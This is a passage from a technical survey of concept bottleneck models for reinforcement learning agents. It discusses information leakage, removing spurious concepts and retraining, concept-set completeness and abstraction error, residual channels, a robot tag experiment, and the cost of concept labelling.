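Dropping criteria slowed the exploitation but did not stop it. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points when none were. The method also cannot supply missing criteria. If a rubric has no penalty for false statements, every random selection from it will lack one too.

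## Why deleting an unwanted concept is often not enough

Deleting a concept that a policy shouldn't rely on may not stop the policy from using the same information. Deletion worked for the opponent's paddle in Pong, where object positions came from the game's memory. But most agents have to estimate their concepts from pictures, and the remaining estimates may still contain the deleted information. The training data also still favour a policy that uses it.

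### One number, two meanings

Suppose the designers of a CoinRun agent delete the concept of distance to the end wall but keep one called "pit ahead". Its label is yes or no, but the concept predictor outputs a probability. When the wall is out of view, the output is 0.97 if there is a pit and 0.03 if there isn't. When the wall is in view, the probabilities are less extreme, at 0.83 and 0.17. All four values are correct when rounded to yes or no, but the action selector receives them unrounded, so it can use any value between 0.1 and 0.9 as a sign that the wall is near.

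Leakage is information that a concept value carries beyond the concept itself. The concept loss does little to discourage it. In a state with a pit, the loss is 0.03 for an output of 0.97 and 0.19 for an output of 0.83. Joint training will still produce the lower output if it carries information about the wall that raises reward enough to outweigh the small increase in loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage using mutual information. A predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ leaks information about the answer $y$, or about another concept $c_j$, if

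$$I(\hat{c}_i;y)>I(c_i;y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad I(\hat{c}_i;c_j)>I(c_i;c_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the concept's true value. If the wall is in view half the time, whether or not there is a pit, the true value of "pit ahead" contains no information about the wall. The estimate contains one bit, which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

### Leakage without pressure from the task

Training the concept predictor on labels alone removes the reward's influence, but some leakage remains. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from the two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. The correct value of both concepts was always "no",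 so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

This happens because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it gets a slightly higher value for "is a 4", although both values round to "no". Two such distances roughly locate an image among all the others. The values for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and position along that direction alone separated odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues defined with random boundaries also leaked, and adding more of them increased the leakage.

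Leakage gets worse when the task needs information that the concepts leave out. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. When those two concepts agree, they determine the answer. When they differ, the answer depends on the third number, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A model given only the true labels for the two concepts could therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two concept values also carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled unit did not reliably absorb that information, and whitening did not prevent leakage.

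In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) also attribute leakage to an insufficient concept set and to concept predictors that are too simple. They found that training the second stage on probabilities gives better answers but makes the concepts less accurate and interventions less effective. Their hard concept models pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. An extended version estimates the concepts in sequence, so each estimate can depend on earlier ones, and a side channel can supply what the concept set lacks.

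### Measuring what leaks

Leakage rarely lowers accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it classify a player as male. The paper tests for leakage by comparing how well the learnt concepts and the true ones predict the answer, starting with the concepts that should be least useful.

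Another measure, the concept-to-label leakage score, applies the definition above to each concept:

$$CTL_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer, so a score of 1 means a concept with an irrelevant label fully reveals the answer. *CBM-Bench* (2026) averages the score over all concepts, which can make a serious leak look small. If one concept out of ten fully reveals the answer and the others reveal nothing about it, the model scores only 0.1.

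A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of model, with one training run each. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer directly from the image. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two models with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108.

A simpler check is to shuffle the concept labels before training. The concepts then mean nothing, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard concept models stayed at or near chance on two sets of everyday images. A stochastic concept bottleneck, which models how concepts vary together, leaked slightly and reached 5% accuracy on the harder set, where chance is 1%. A model built without human concept labels was almost as accurate as before the shuffle.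 Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced its concept estimates with the true values, presumably because this overwrote the leaked information.

Measures based on mutual information depend on how it is estimated. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the estimate's stability depends on the classifier used, and they validated their own measure mainly on artificial data. For a deleted concept, the most useful measure is how much information the remaining concept estimates contain about it. Designers can calculate this only if they keep the deleted concept's labels.

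### Blocking leakage or allowing it

The results from hard concept models with shuffled labels support the idea that rounding helps, at least for yes-or-no concepts. Rounding turns both 0.83 and 0.97 into "yes", which removes the message about the wall. Rounding is less suitable for a distance in a game, because the policy needs more than two values and small differences between them can carry a message. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together contain a surprising amount of information about an image.

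*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps continuous values but penalises them for differing from a target that depends only on the label. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 or −3. Values of 0.83 and 0.97 correspond to raw scores of about 1.6 and 3.5, and the penalty would pull both towards 3. Training also adds random noise to each value, which makes the remaining differences harder to use. For continuous concepts, the target is proportional to the label.

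Neither remedy guarantees that the predictor uses the right part of the picture. If it mistakes the end wall for a pit, rounding still produces a "yes". The penalty discourages such mistakes only in states that appear in the training data.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against removing all leakage, because most real concept sets are incomplete and a model without leakage is then inaccurate. One bird classifier in the paper had 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled units. It was trained with an extra loss that penalised wrong answers it gave after its concept estimates were replaced with the true values. The classifier identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model that had only the 22 concepts, and it also responded better to interventions. For a typical species, 4.3 of the classifier's five most important inputs were the same as in the 22-concept model, compared with 2.0 without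 the extra loss.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its concepts properly, but it doesn't settle whether the model avoids shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga considers shortcuts a legitimate concern but does not try to rebut it, on the grounds that they affect neural networks in general. It is the main concern for someone who has deleted a concept, because 500 unlabelled units can encode the background behind a bird as easily as a useful feature that nobody labelled.

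### Six people delete concepts

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) tested deletion directly. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, contains images of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. About 95% of the birds in the training images are on the matching background. A second dataset, MetaShift, contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious feature.

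The study used two kinds of classifier. Post-hoc CBM uses a network that relates pictures to text to score each image against phrases such as "forest" or "hooked seabird beak", and a final layer adds up the scores. This classifier relies on only about 10 to 30 phrases from a much longer list. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 small image patterns and bases its answer on those. Neither had human concept labels, so the study tests repairing a concept bottleneck, not concept-level supervision as a whole.

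Six computer science graduate students marked which of the concepts used by each classifier seemed spurious. For PIP-Net they largely agreed (97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift), but for Post-hoc CBM agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%. Their task was also easier than checking an unfamiliar system, because they knew from the instructions that the models had learnt shortcuts, and the researchers had deliberately included possibly spurious phrases in the concept list.

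The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the classifier does worst. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, over three training runs for the original classifiers and over the six people's sessions for the rest.

| | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
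| Original classifier | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 52.4% ± 2.0 |
| Deletion alone | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 73.9% ± 15.0 | 55.0% ± 2.6 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 84.4% ± 2.7 | 53.3% ± 2.1 |
| Deletion and CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 89.3% ± 1.3 | 57.3% ± 3.1 |

CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own retraining method, did best of the four on both classifiers and both datasets. However, its 51.9% for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds is close to chance, since there are only two classes, and that figure varied widely between sessions. The gain for PIP-Net on Waterbirds is smaller but more consistent, and its gain on MetaShift is only slightly larger than the spread.

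Deletion alone slightly helped PIP-Net and usually hurt Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM, with so few concepts, had relied on background concepts instead of useful ones. Three of its five most important concepts for waterbirds were "sea", "harbor" and "lake", so deleting them left little evidence for that class.

The final layer may also have become unbalanced, because its remaining weights had been set to work together with the deleted ones. A test that involved telling blond from dark hair in photographs of faces fits this explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo, rather than a person, marked which concepts were spurious. Deletion alone cut average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, which is far below chance, whereas a classifier that had only lost information would be closer to guessing.

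### Why the background comes back

Ordinary retraining can correct the balance of the weights, but it uses the same images. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and a classifier that uses only the background gets 4,555 of them right. Deleting the concept "sea" does not change how well the background predicts the label, so any other concept that separates water from land can replace it. Ordinary retraining does not favour concepts that describe the bird, such as its beak, over these background concepts.

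The retrained Post-hoc CBM did this. "Sea", "harbor" and "lake" were gone, but "beach" and "water" were among its top five concepts for waterbirds. For landbirds, "bamboo" had replaced "forest" and "tree". All the new concepts came from the long list of phrases. The students had seen only the phrases that the original classifier used, so they probably couldn't have marked most of these replacements. In the cat and dog pictures, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a sign of an indoor scene.

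PIP-Net can also recover a shortcut through retraining, which adjusts the whole network. A pattern that used to respond to part of a bird can start responding to the background. This may be why PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was lower after ordinary retraining than after deletion alone. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) removes a concept quickly by approximating the model that retraining would have produced. If the approximation is good, the edited model should have the same weakness as a retrained one when the data are biased.

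### How CBDebug changes the training data

CBDebug uses the marked concepts to find the training images that support the shortcut. It then gives those images less weight, alters some of them, and retrains the classifier.

First, the original classifier scores every training image on the marked concepts. An image of a duck on a lake, for example, gets a high score for "lake". These scores serve as rough labels for the background, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

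The next step, called permutation weighting, makes a second copy of the data in which the class labels have been shuffled. In the copy, a high score for "lake" is no more common among waterbirds than among landbirds. A separate classifier $\eta$ then learns to estimate the probability that a pair of class $y_i$ and concept scores $v_i$ comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of image $i$ is

$$u_i=\frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}$$

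Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land, but about 825 would if class and background were independent. A perfect $\eta$ would output $825/(825+56)\approx0.94$ for these images, which gives a weight of about 14.7. The table compares such ideal weights, calculated from the group sizes, with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one randomly chosen participant.

| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | Average weight in CBDebug |
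|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The actual weights correct only part of the bias. Before weighting, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds were on water. After weighting, the shares are about 61% and 12%. The background still helps predict the type of bird, but a classifier that relies on it now has a much higher weighted error. Larger weights would bring the shares closer together, but the result would depend heavily on 56 images.

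The last step alters images with low weights, because these fit the shortcut. To get the probability of altering an image, CBDebug subtracts the image's weight from the largest weight, rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1, and usually squares them. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends 75% of the chosen image with 25% of a picture of a marked concept. For example, it might blend bamboo into an image of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird". For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that strongly activate the marked concepts.

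After retraining, all five of Post-hoc CBM's top concepts for waterbirds described the bird, including "duck-like body" and "orange wings". Reweighting accounted for most of the improvement. Alone, it raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 55.6%, while altering images alone left it at 25.9%. PIP-Net needed both steps, since neither alone raised its accuracy above 75.5%.

Human feedback seems to add a modest amount. Learning from Failure, which looks for biased examples without anyone marking concepts, brought PIP-Net to 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, compared with 79.4% and 57.3% for CBDebug. When GPT-3.5-turbo marked the concepts instead of a person, CBDebug raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 58.3%. In the hair-colour test, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

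### What carries over to a policy

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug only on image classifiers. Its first step would transfer easily to reinforcement learning, since a program can score the states an agent visits on any marked concept. Reweighting is harder to transfer because a policy's actions affect which data it trains on, so weights that suit the states it currently visits may be wrong after the next update. Designers would have to recalculate them throughout training.

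Permutation weighting also needs a correct answer for each example, which reward does not provide. Using the agent's own action as the answer would not help much. A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle almost never moves against it, so there would be few exceptions to weight more heavily.

Designers could use a concept label instead, such as which half of the screen the ball is in. In the earlier invented example, the ball and the opponent's paddle are in the same half 99% of the time. To make their positions independent, designers would have to give each state where the halves differ a weight of 50. About 20 steps in a batch of 2,000 would then carry half the total weight, which would probably make training unstable. Weighting individual steps also changes what the policy optimises, because the weighted average is no longer the expected return.

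Reweighting cannot work in CoinRun's original levels because the coin is always at the wall, which leaves no exceptions to give more weight. Waterbirds, by contrast, has 240 images in which the bird and the background don't match. The recordings that taught robots to follow the camera position also contained no exceptions.

The concept predictor is a better candidate, because it learns from labelled states much as a classifier learns from labelled images. Designers could give more weight to frames in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are far apart, or paste the paddle in at a different height and keep the label for the ball. Pasting is riskier when training the action selector, because the reward stored with each frame came from the original game, and the position of the opponent's paddle affects whether a shot scores.

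Designers of a policy have an advantage over designers of a classifier because they can often change the environment and collect new experience. For example, after deleting the concept of the opponent's paddle, they can retrain the agent on a mix of ordinary Pong and LazyEnemy. The agent then receives real rewards in cases where the shortcut fails, so following the paddle through some other concept no longer helps. If the agent still moves differently when only the opponent's paddle has moved, the deleted information is reaching the action selector by another route.

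## What happens when the concept set is incomplete

Deleting a concept can also remove information the policy needs. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost's colour shows whether the player can eat it or should run from it. Delfosse and colleagues use colour as an example of a concept that is necessary in this game but irrelevant in Pong. Without it, two states can have identical concept values, so a policy with no residual has to do the same thing in both, even if the player should chase the ghost in one and flee from it in the other.

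A concept set is complete for a policy if states that need different actions always differ in at least one concept. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$\pi^*(s)\neq\pi^*(s')\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(s)\neq g(s')$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $g(s)$ is the list of concept values in state $s$. The concepts can ignore a great deal and still meet this condition. Two states may look entirely different on the screen and share all their concept values, as long as the same action is best in both.

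Raman and colleagues also use a stricter condition, under which two states must differ in some concept if any action leads to a different return in one than in the other. The weaker condition is enough for some policy that uses only the concepts to be optimal. But an agent learns from returns, and if it can't tell apart two states with different returns, its experience in one gives misleading estimates for the other.

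### Measuring what the concepts miss

Few concept sets meet the stricter condition exactly, so it helps to measure how far a set falls short. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the best policy afterwards. The abstraction error of a concept set is

$$\epsilon(g)=\max_{s,s':\,g(s)=g(s')}\ \max_a\,|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|$$

The error is the largest difference in return between any two states that have the same concept values when the agent takes the same action in both. An error of zero means that the concepts merge only interchangeable states.

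Raman and colleagues give an example with four states, numbered 1 to 4, in a loop. At each step the agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns 1 point for each step it begins in state 1 or 3 and nothing in state 2 or 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts in state 1 or 3 and stays there forever has a return of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. An agent that starts in state 2 or 4 earns nothing on the first step while it moves to a neighbouring state and then stays there, so its return is $0.9\times10=9$. The average return over the four starting states is 9.5.

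Suppose the agent can have only one yes-or-no concept. If that concept is "the state's number is even", the agent can stay when the number is odd and move when it is even, which earns the full 9.5. It can't tell state 1 from state 3, but it doesn't need to because it stays in both, and the abstraction error is zero.

The concept "the state's number is a multiple of 3" is true only of state 3, so the agent can't tell the other three states apart. It should stay in state 1 and move in states 2 and 4, but it has to use one rule for all three. It does best by moving in one direction, say right, until it reaches state 3. It then earns 10 starting from state 3, 9 from state 2, $1+0.9\times9=9.1$ from state 1 and $0.9\times9.1=8.19$ from state 4. The average is about 9.1.

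The abstraction error of this second concept is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 but $0.9\times9=8.1$ in states 2 and 4.

### A loose guarantee

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on how much return an agent can lose by treating similar states as one. Raman and colleagues apply it to concepts:

$$V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\pi_c^*}(s)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

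The left side is the return the agent loses from state $s$ when its policy $\pi_c^*$ can use only the concepts. For the second concept in the loop, the limit is $2\times1.9/0.01=380$. The largest actual loss is 0.9, in state 1, and no policy can earn more than 10.

The bound is also loose for much smaller errors. If no reward is above 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, an abstraction error of 0.1 allows a loss of 20, which is twice the maximum possible return. Abel and colleagues note that the bound is uninformative once it reaches that maximum. It is therefore informative only for errors below 0.05 when $\gamma=0.9$, and below 0.005 when $\gamma=0.99$, even though returns can then be as high as 100.

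A tighter limit follows from a standard result in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated return loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in its estimates. If the returns in merged states differ by at most $\epsilon$, an estimate halfway between the highest and lowest is wrong by at most $\epsilon/2$ in each state, so the loss is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the example with an error of 0.1, this lowers the limit from 20 to 1. However, calculating these estimates requires knowing the best policy's returns exactly, and an agent that trains on merged states may not find the policy they produce.

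Both limits depend on the worst pair of states, so a pair that rarely occurs can make a good concept set look bad. This makes them poor predictions of how well an agent will perform. They still guarantee that the possible loss shrinks to zero as the abstraction error does, so the error is a sensible quantity to reduce.

### Choosing concepts automatically

Raman and colleagues based an algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), on this idea. It chooses a fixed number of concepts from a longer list of yes-or-no candidates supplied by people or a language model.

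The designers first train an ordinary policy without concepts, along with a network that estimates the return of each action. They run the policy and record the states it visits. For each pair of recorded states, DRS compares each action's estimated return in the two states and takes the largest difference. It then searches for the concepts that minimize the sum of these differences over the pairs they fail to separate. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the ordinary policy acts differently in the two states.

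The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, but DRS took less than ten minutes even on Pong, which had 228 candidate concepts. Only a small fraction of the possible combinations of concept values occur during play, and 200,000 steps of Pong contained just 1,951 distinct ones.

Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the concept set with the smallest abstraction error, but their proof doesn't cover the version they tested. The proof applies only to a version that separates pairs strictly in order of their difference and has no 75% rule. In their experiments, they added the 75% rule and dropped the strict ordering, which had lowered performance in one environment.

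A variant called DRS-log accounts for the concept predictor's mistakes. If the predictor gets a concept right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, two states that differ in that concept receive different predictions $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of the time. At 85% accuracy, the figure is 74.5%. DRS-log may therefore choose two concepts that separate the same states, so that one can make up for errors in the other.

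The researchers tested both versions on CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), MiniGrid (fetching a key to open a door), Pong, Boxing and a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. The algorithms could keep a quarter of the candidates. When the concept values were correct, DRS beat the best of three simpler selection methods by 159% in CartPole, 44% in insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When a network had to predict the concepts, both versions were the best or close to the best possible in all four environments they tested.

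The concepts DRS chose in MiniGrid help explain the improvement. It consistently kept concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which two of the simpler methods left out. The agent needs this information to choose between turning and moving forward.

A test on bird photographs gives only weak evidence that DRS finds the features that matter for decisions. From 312 candidates, DRS chose the same 112 features that earlier researchers had picked by hand, but so did a method that simply takes the features that vary most.

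The experiments also show that missing concepts limit how well an agent can perform. In CartPole, agents with only two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100, while agents with three concepts and 95% accurate predictors reached 77. In MiniGrid, more accurate predictors made training faster, but more concepts raised agents' final scores.

### A game of robot tag

Zabounidis and colleagues built their hard and soft policies for a game of tag, and they used the same game to measure how much particular missing concepts hurt performance. Two equal-sized teams of robots play on a field with a goal area. The attackers win if any of them reaches the goal. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or if time runs out. A robot can tag an opponent that is close by and in front of it, and a tagged robot leaves the game.

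Only the defenders learn. The attackers pick one of three fixed strategies at random: they sweep up the left side, sweep up the right side or act randomly. Each defender receives the positions, velocities and orientations of all the robots as numbers, so it doesn't have to interpret images. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn, or try to tag. The researchers defined five concepts:

- range: whether an opponent is close enough to tag and in front of the defender
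- strategy: which of the three strategies the attackers are following
- target: which opponent the defender should pursue
- orientation: the angle from the defender to each opponent
- position: the distance from the defender to each opponent

The table shows the share of games that the defenders won when each team had two robots. In the last column, a program replaced the concept estimates with the correct values at every step.

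| Defenders' policy | Simulation | Real robots | Real robots, concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five concepts, no residual | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Range, strategy and target, no residual | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
| Range, strategy and target, with a residual | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| No concepts | 0.19 | 0.35 | not applicable |

In simulation, removing the orientation and position concepts cut the win rate from 0.83 to 0.23, hardly better than having no concepts at all. The remaining concepts are incomplete because they don't determine which way the defender should turn toward an attacker. Range, strategy and target can have the same values whether the attacker is to the left or the right.

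A policy with only orientation and position won 80% of its games, so the number of concepts was not the problem. A person describing how to play tag might well list the tactics but forget to mention angles and distances, which were almost all the defenders needed.

The soft policy had the same three tactical concepts as the policy that won 23%, plus a residual. It won 51% of its games on average, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points over two training runs, so one policy won roughly a fifth and the other roughly four fifths. A residual can therefore make up for missing concepts, but it learns what to encode only from reward, and this does not always work. With five robots on each side, the soft policy won 32% of its games, about the same as a policy without concepts (31%) and far less than the full concept policy (78%).

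### From simulation to real robots

For the real games, Zabounidis and colleagues put the policies on four small wheeled robots without further training. A motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions and orientations. The real robots were less agile than the simulated ones, and tagged robots had to drive off the field instead of vanishing, so they were briefly in the way.

The full concept policy won five of its 20 games and the policy without concepts won seven of its 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so few games. The policy without concepts had also learnt a crude routine of driving in circles and repeatedly trying to tag, regardless of what its opponents did, so changes in how they moved made little difference to it.

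When a program corrected all the concepts, the full concept policy won 19 of its 20 games, so its action selector still worked on real robots. The failure was in its concept predictor, which predicted the wrong target 92% of the time, compared with 20% in simulation. The predictor's typical error in the angle to an opponent also rose from about 18 degrees to more than 100. When the program corrected only orientation and position, the policy won 16 games.

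The program that made these corrections needed the correct values at every step, and robots with access to such a program would not need a concept predictor. The 95% win rate is good evidence of what went wrong, but not of how well the robots could play by themselves.

Correcting the soft policy's three concepts did not help, as the policy won two games without corrections and none with them. Its information about angles and distances was presumably in the residual, which nobody could correct because its units had no labels.

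### With a residual or without one

Designers with an incomplete concept set therefore have to weigh performance against the risk of shortcuts. Including a residual can recover some of the performance lost to the missing concepts, but a shortcut can pass through it because it is unlabelled.

In the earlier invented Pong example, an agent earned more by following the opponent's paddle than by following the ball. If the designers delete the paddle from the concepts but add a residual, the residual can carry the paddle's position, so the agent can still follow the paddle.

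A residual can make an image classifier much more accurate when concepts are missing. Marcou and colleagues reduced a set of 85 animal concepts to 9. Classifiers without a residual then identified 68% of the animals, while their own classifier, with 20 residual units, identified 92%, about as many as an ordinary network. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76%, so much of the improvement probably came from information that those concepts don't contain. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether that information describes the animal or its habitat.

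Larger residuals make the concepts easier to ignore. In a bird classification test, correcting the concepts barely changed the accuracy of a classifier with 500 residual units. Corrections worked again when training penalised wrong answers given after correction, using a penalty like Espinosa Zarlenga's.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its residual. They run each input twice, once normally and once with the residual replaced by values that don't depend on the input, and count how often the answer stays the same. They found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the residual, and that penalising differences between the two runs reduced this reliance. Designers could test a policy the same way, by counting how often its chosen action changes when the residual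 is replaced.

A model may use its residual even when the concept set is complete. Debot and Marra describe a task where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule, so a model with a linear final layer must use the residual to get the answer. Designers who choose a very simple action selector for readability may therefore shift more of the decision into the residual, which nobody can read.

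Another way to limit the residual is dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the model can't depend on them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that the dropout rate controls how much a classifier relies on its residual, and that more complete concept sets need less dropout.

Residuals can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to images and then corrected all the concepts. After the corrections, ordinary bottleneck models performed as well as they did on clean images. Many models with a residual or a similar bypass did not, because the corrections didn't remove the noise's effect on the residual. The soft policy on the real robots may have failed for the same reason.

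Their own classifier, MixCEM, gives each concept a separate residual and lets less of it through when the concept prediction is uncertain. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the concept, the model multiplies the residual by

$$1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At $p=0.97$, about 81% of the residual gets through. At $p=0.83$ it is 34%, and at $p=0.5$ nothing does.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on the birds with changed backgrounds, using an incomplete concept set. MixCEM was more accurate than the other models they tested on both the training backgrounds and the changed ones. With all concepts corrected, its accuracy on the changed backgrounds was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of one close competitor. This is fairly direct evidence that a model with a residual can still resist a spurious feature to some extent.

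But the method works only if the change makes the concept predictor less certain. If the opponent's paddle in Pong stops moving while the ball is visible, the predictor may be as certain as before. The residual would then keep supplying the paddle's position.

Designers could instead use a residual temporarily to find out what is missing. They would train one policy with a residual and one without, and a large gap between their returns would suggest that the concept set is incomplete. They could then look for states that have the same concept values but in which the policy with the residual acts differently. In the tag game, they should find pairs of states with an attacker on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a person could name the missing concept. They would then train the final policy with the new concept and no residual. This would take several rounds of training, and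 it depends on people recognising what distinguishes the states. People would also have to recognise differences that should not be added as concepts, such as the position of the opponent's paddle.

### When reward selects the shortcut

Automatic selection may not avoid the dilemma. An algorithm can search a much longer list of concepts than a person would, but choosing them by how much they help the agent earn reward could bring a shortcut back. This is an inference from how DRS works, which Raman and colleagues did not test.

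The candidate concepts for Pong include the height and speed of the opponent's paddle. The paddle's height almost always matches the ball's, so "the opponent's paddle is in the upper half" separates nearly the same pairs of states as "the ball is in the upper half". DRS selects concepts only by the states they separate, so its criterion does little to favour the ball concept over the paddle concept.

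Imperfect concept predictors could make DRS-log more likely to choose the paddle. DRS-log accounts for the predictor's accuracy on each concept, and a paddle that is always visible is probably easier to predict than a flickering ball.

The ordinary policy that DRS starts from could have the same effect. If that policy follows the opponent's paddle, as many pixel-based agents do in Pong, its actions depend mainly on where that paddle is, so the paddle's position is the concept that best separates the states in which the policy acts differently. DRS would then pass the original policy's shortcut on to the new policy as a labelled concept.

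In CoinRun's original training levels, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end wall separate exactly the same states, so any choice between them would be arbitrary. Designers could remove suspicious candidates from the list beforehand. They could also train the ordinary policy on levels where the coin moves and record its states there, so that the two distances no longer give the same information. Both precautions require designers to suspect the wall already. If the list is readable, they might at least notice the wall among the chosen concepts.

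### Concepts that the reward does not need

A concept set can be complete for the reward and still leave out something that people care about. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for fast deliveries and has no penalty for passing close to people. Two states that differ only in whether someone is standing beside the route then have the same return for every action. Merging them adds no abstraction error, so DRS need not keep the concept "person nearby".

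Without that concept, a policy with no residual cannot slow down for people, because it must act the same way whether or not someone is there. The constraint that stops a policy from following a spurious feature also stops it from responding to a hazard that nobody labelled. If the designers later add a penalty for passing too close to people, the robot still can't tell when the penalty applies. It might learn to drive slowly everywhere, but not to slow down only near people.

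The designers need to both add the concept and make the reward depend on it. If they added the concept without changing the reward, the policy could respond to people, but training would not reward it for doing so.

Some hazards affect the reward but are too rare to influence the selection. DRS compares states that a trained policy visits, and a competent policy rarely gets into danger. A concept that matters only in the last second before a collision would separate very few of the recorded pairs, so DRS could drop it in favour of one that slightly improves routine driving. Designers could reduce this risk by adding dangerous states to the sample. They could also run the selection again with a measure of harm in place of reward, though this would protect only against harms that someone had thought to measure.

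Espinosa Zarlenga points out that it is hard to identify in advance all the concepts a task will need. In the insulin simulation, for example, the concepts come from six quantities based on blood sugar and its recent trend, carbohydrate intake, the insulin still active in the body and recent doses. These leave out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar. If exercise never varies in the simulated data, no test on those data, including the abstraction error, will reveal the omission. A person with diabetes would probably notice it immediately.

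## The cost and accuracy of concept labels

Labelling concepts takes more work for a reinforcement learning policy than for a classifier. A classifier learns from a fixed set of images, such as the 4,795 in Waterbirds, so people can label each image once and reuse the labels in every training run. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data. It may pass through ten million states in training, and it reaches new kinds of state as it improves, so nobody can label them all in advance. The next training run visits different states, which the existing labels may not cover.

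Joint training needs a label for each of these states, because the concept loss is part of each update. At ten seconds per state, a person would need about 14 years of full-time work to label ten million states. Most experiments avoid manual labelling by reading the labels from the simulator, which isn't possible for a robot that only has a camera.

### Choosing which states to label

LICORICE, which alternates between training the concept predictor and training the action selector, divides a fixed budget of labels equally among its rounds. In each round it chooses the states to label in two steps.

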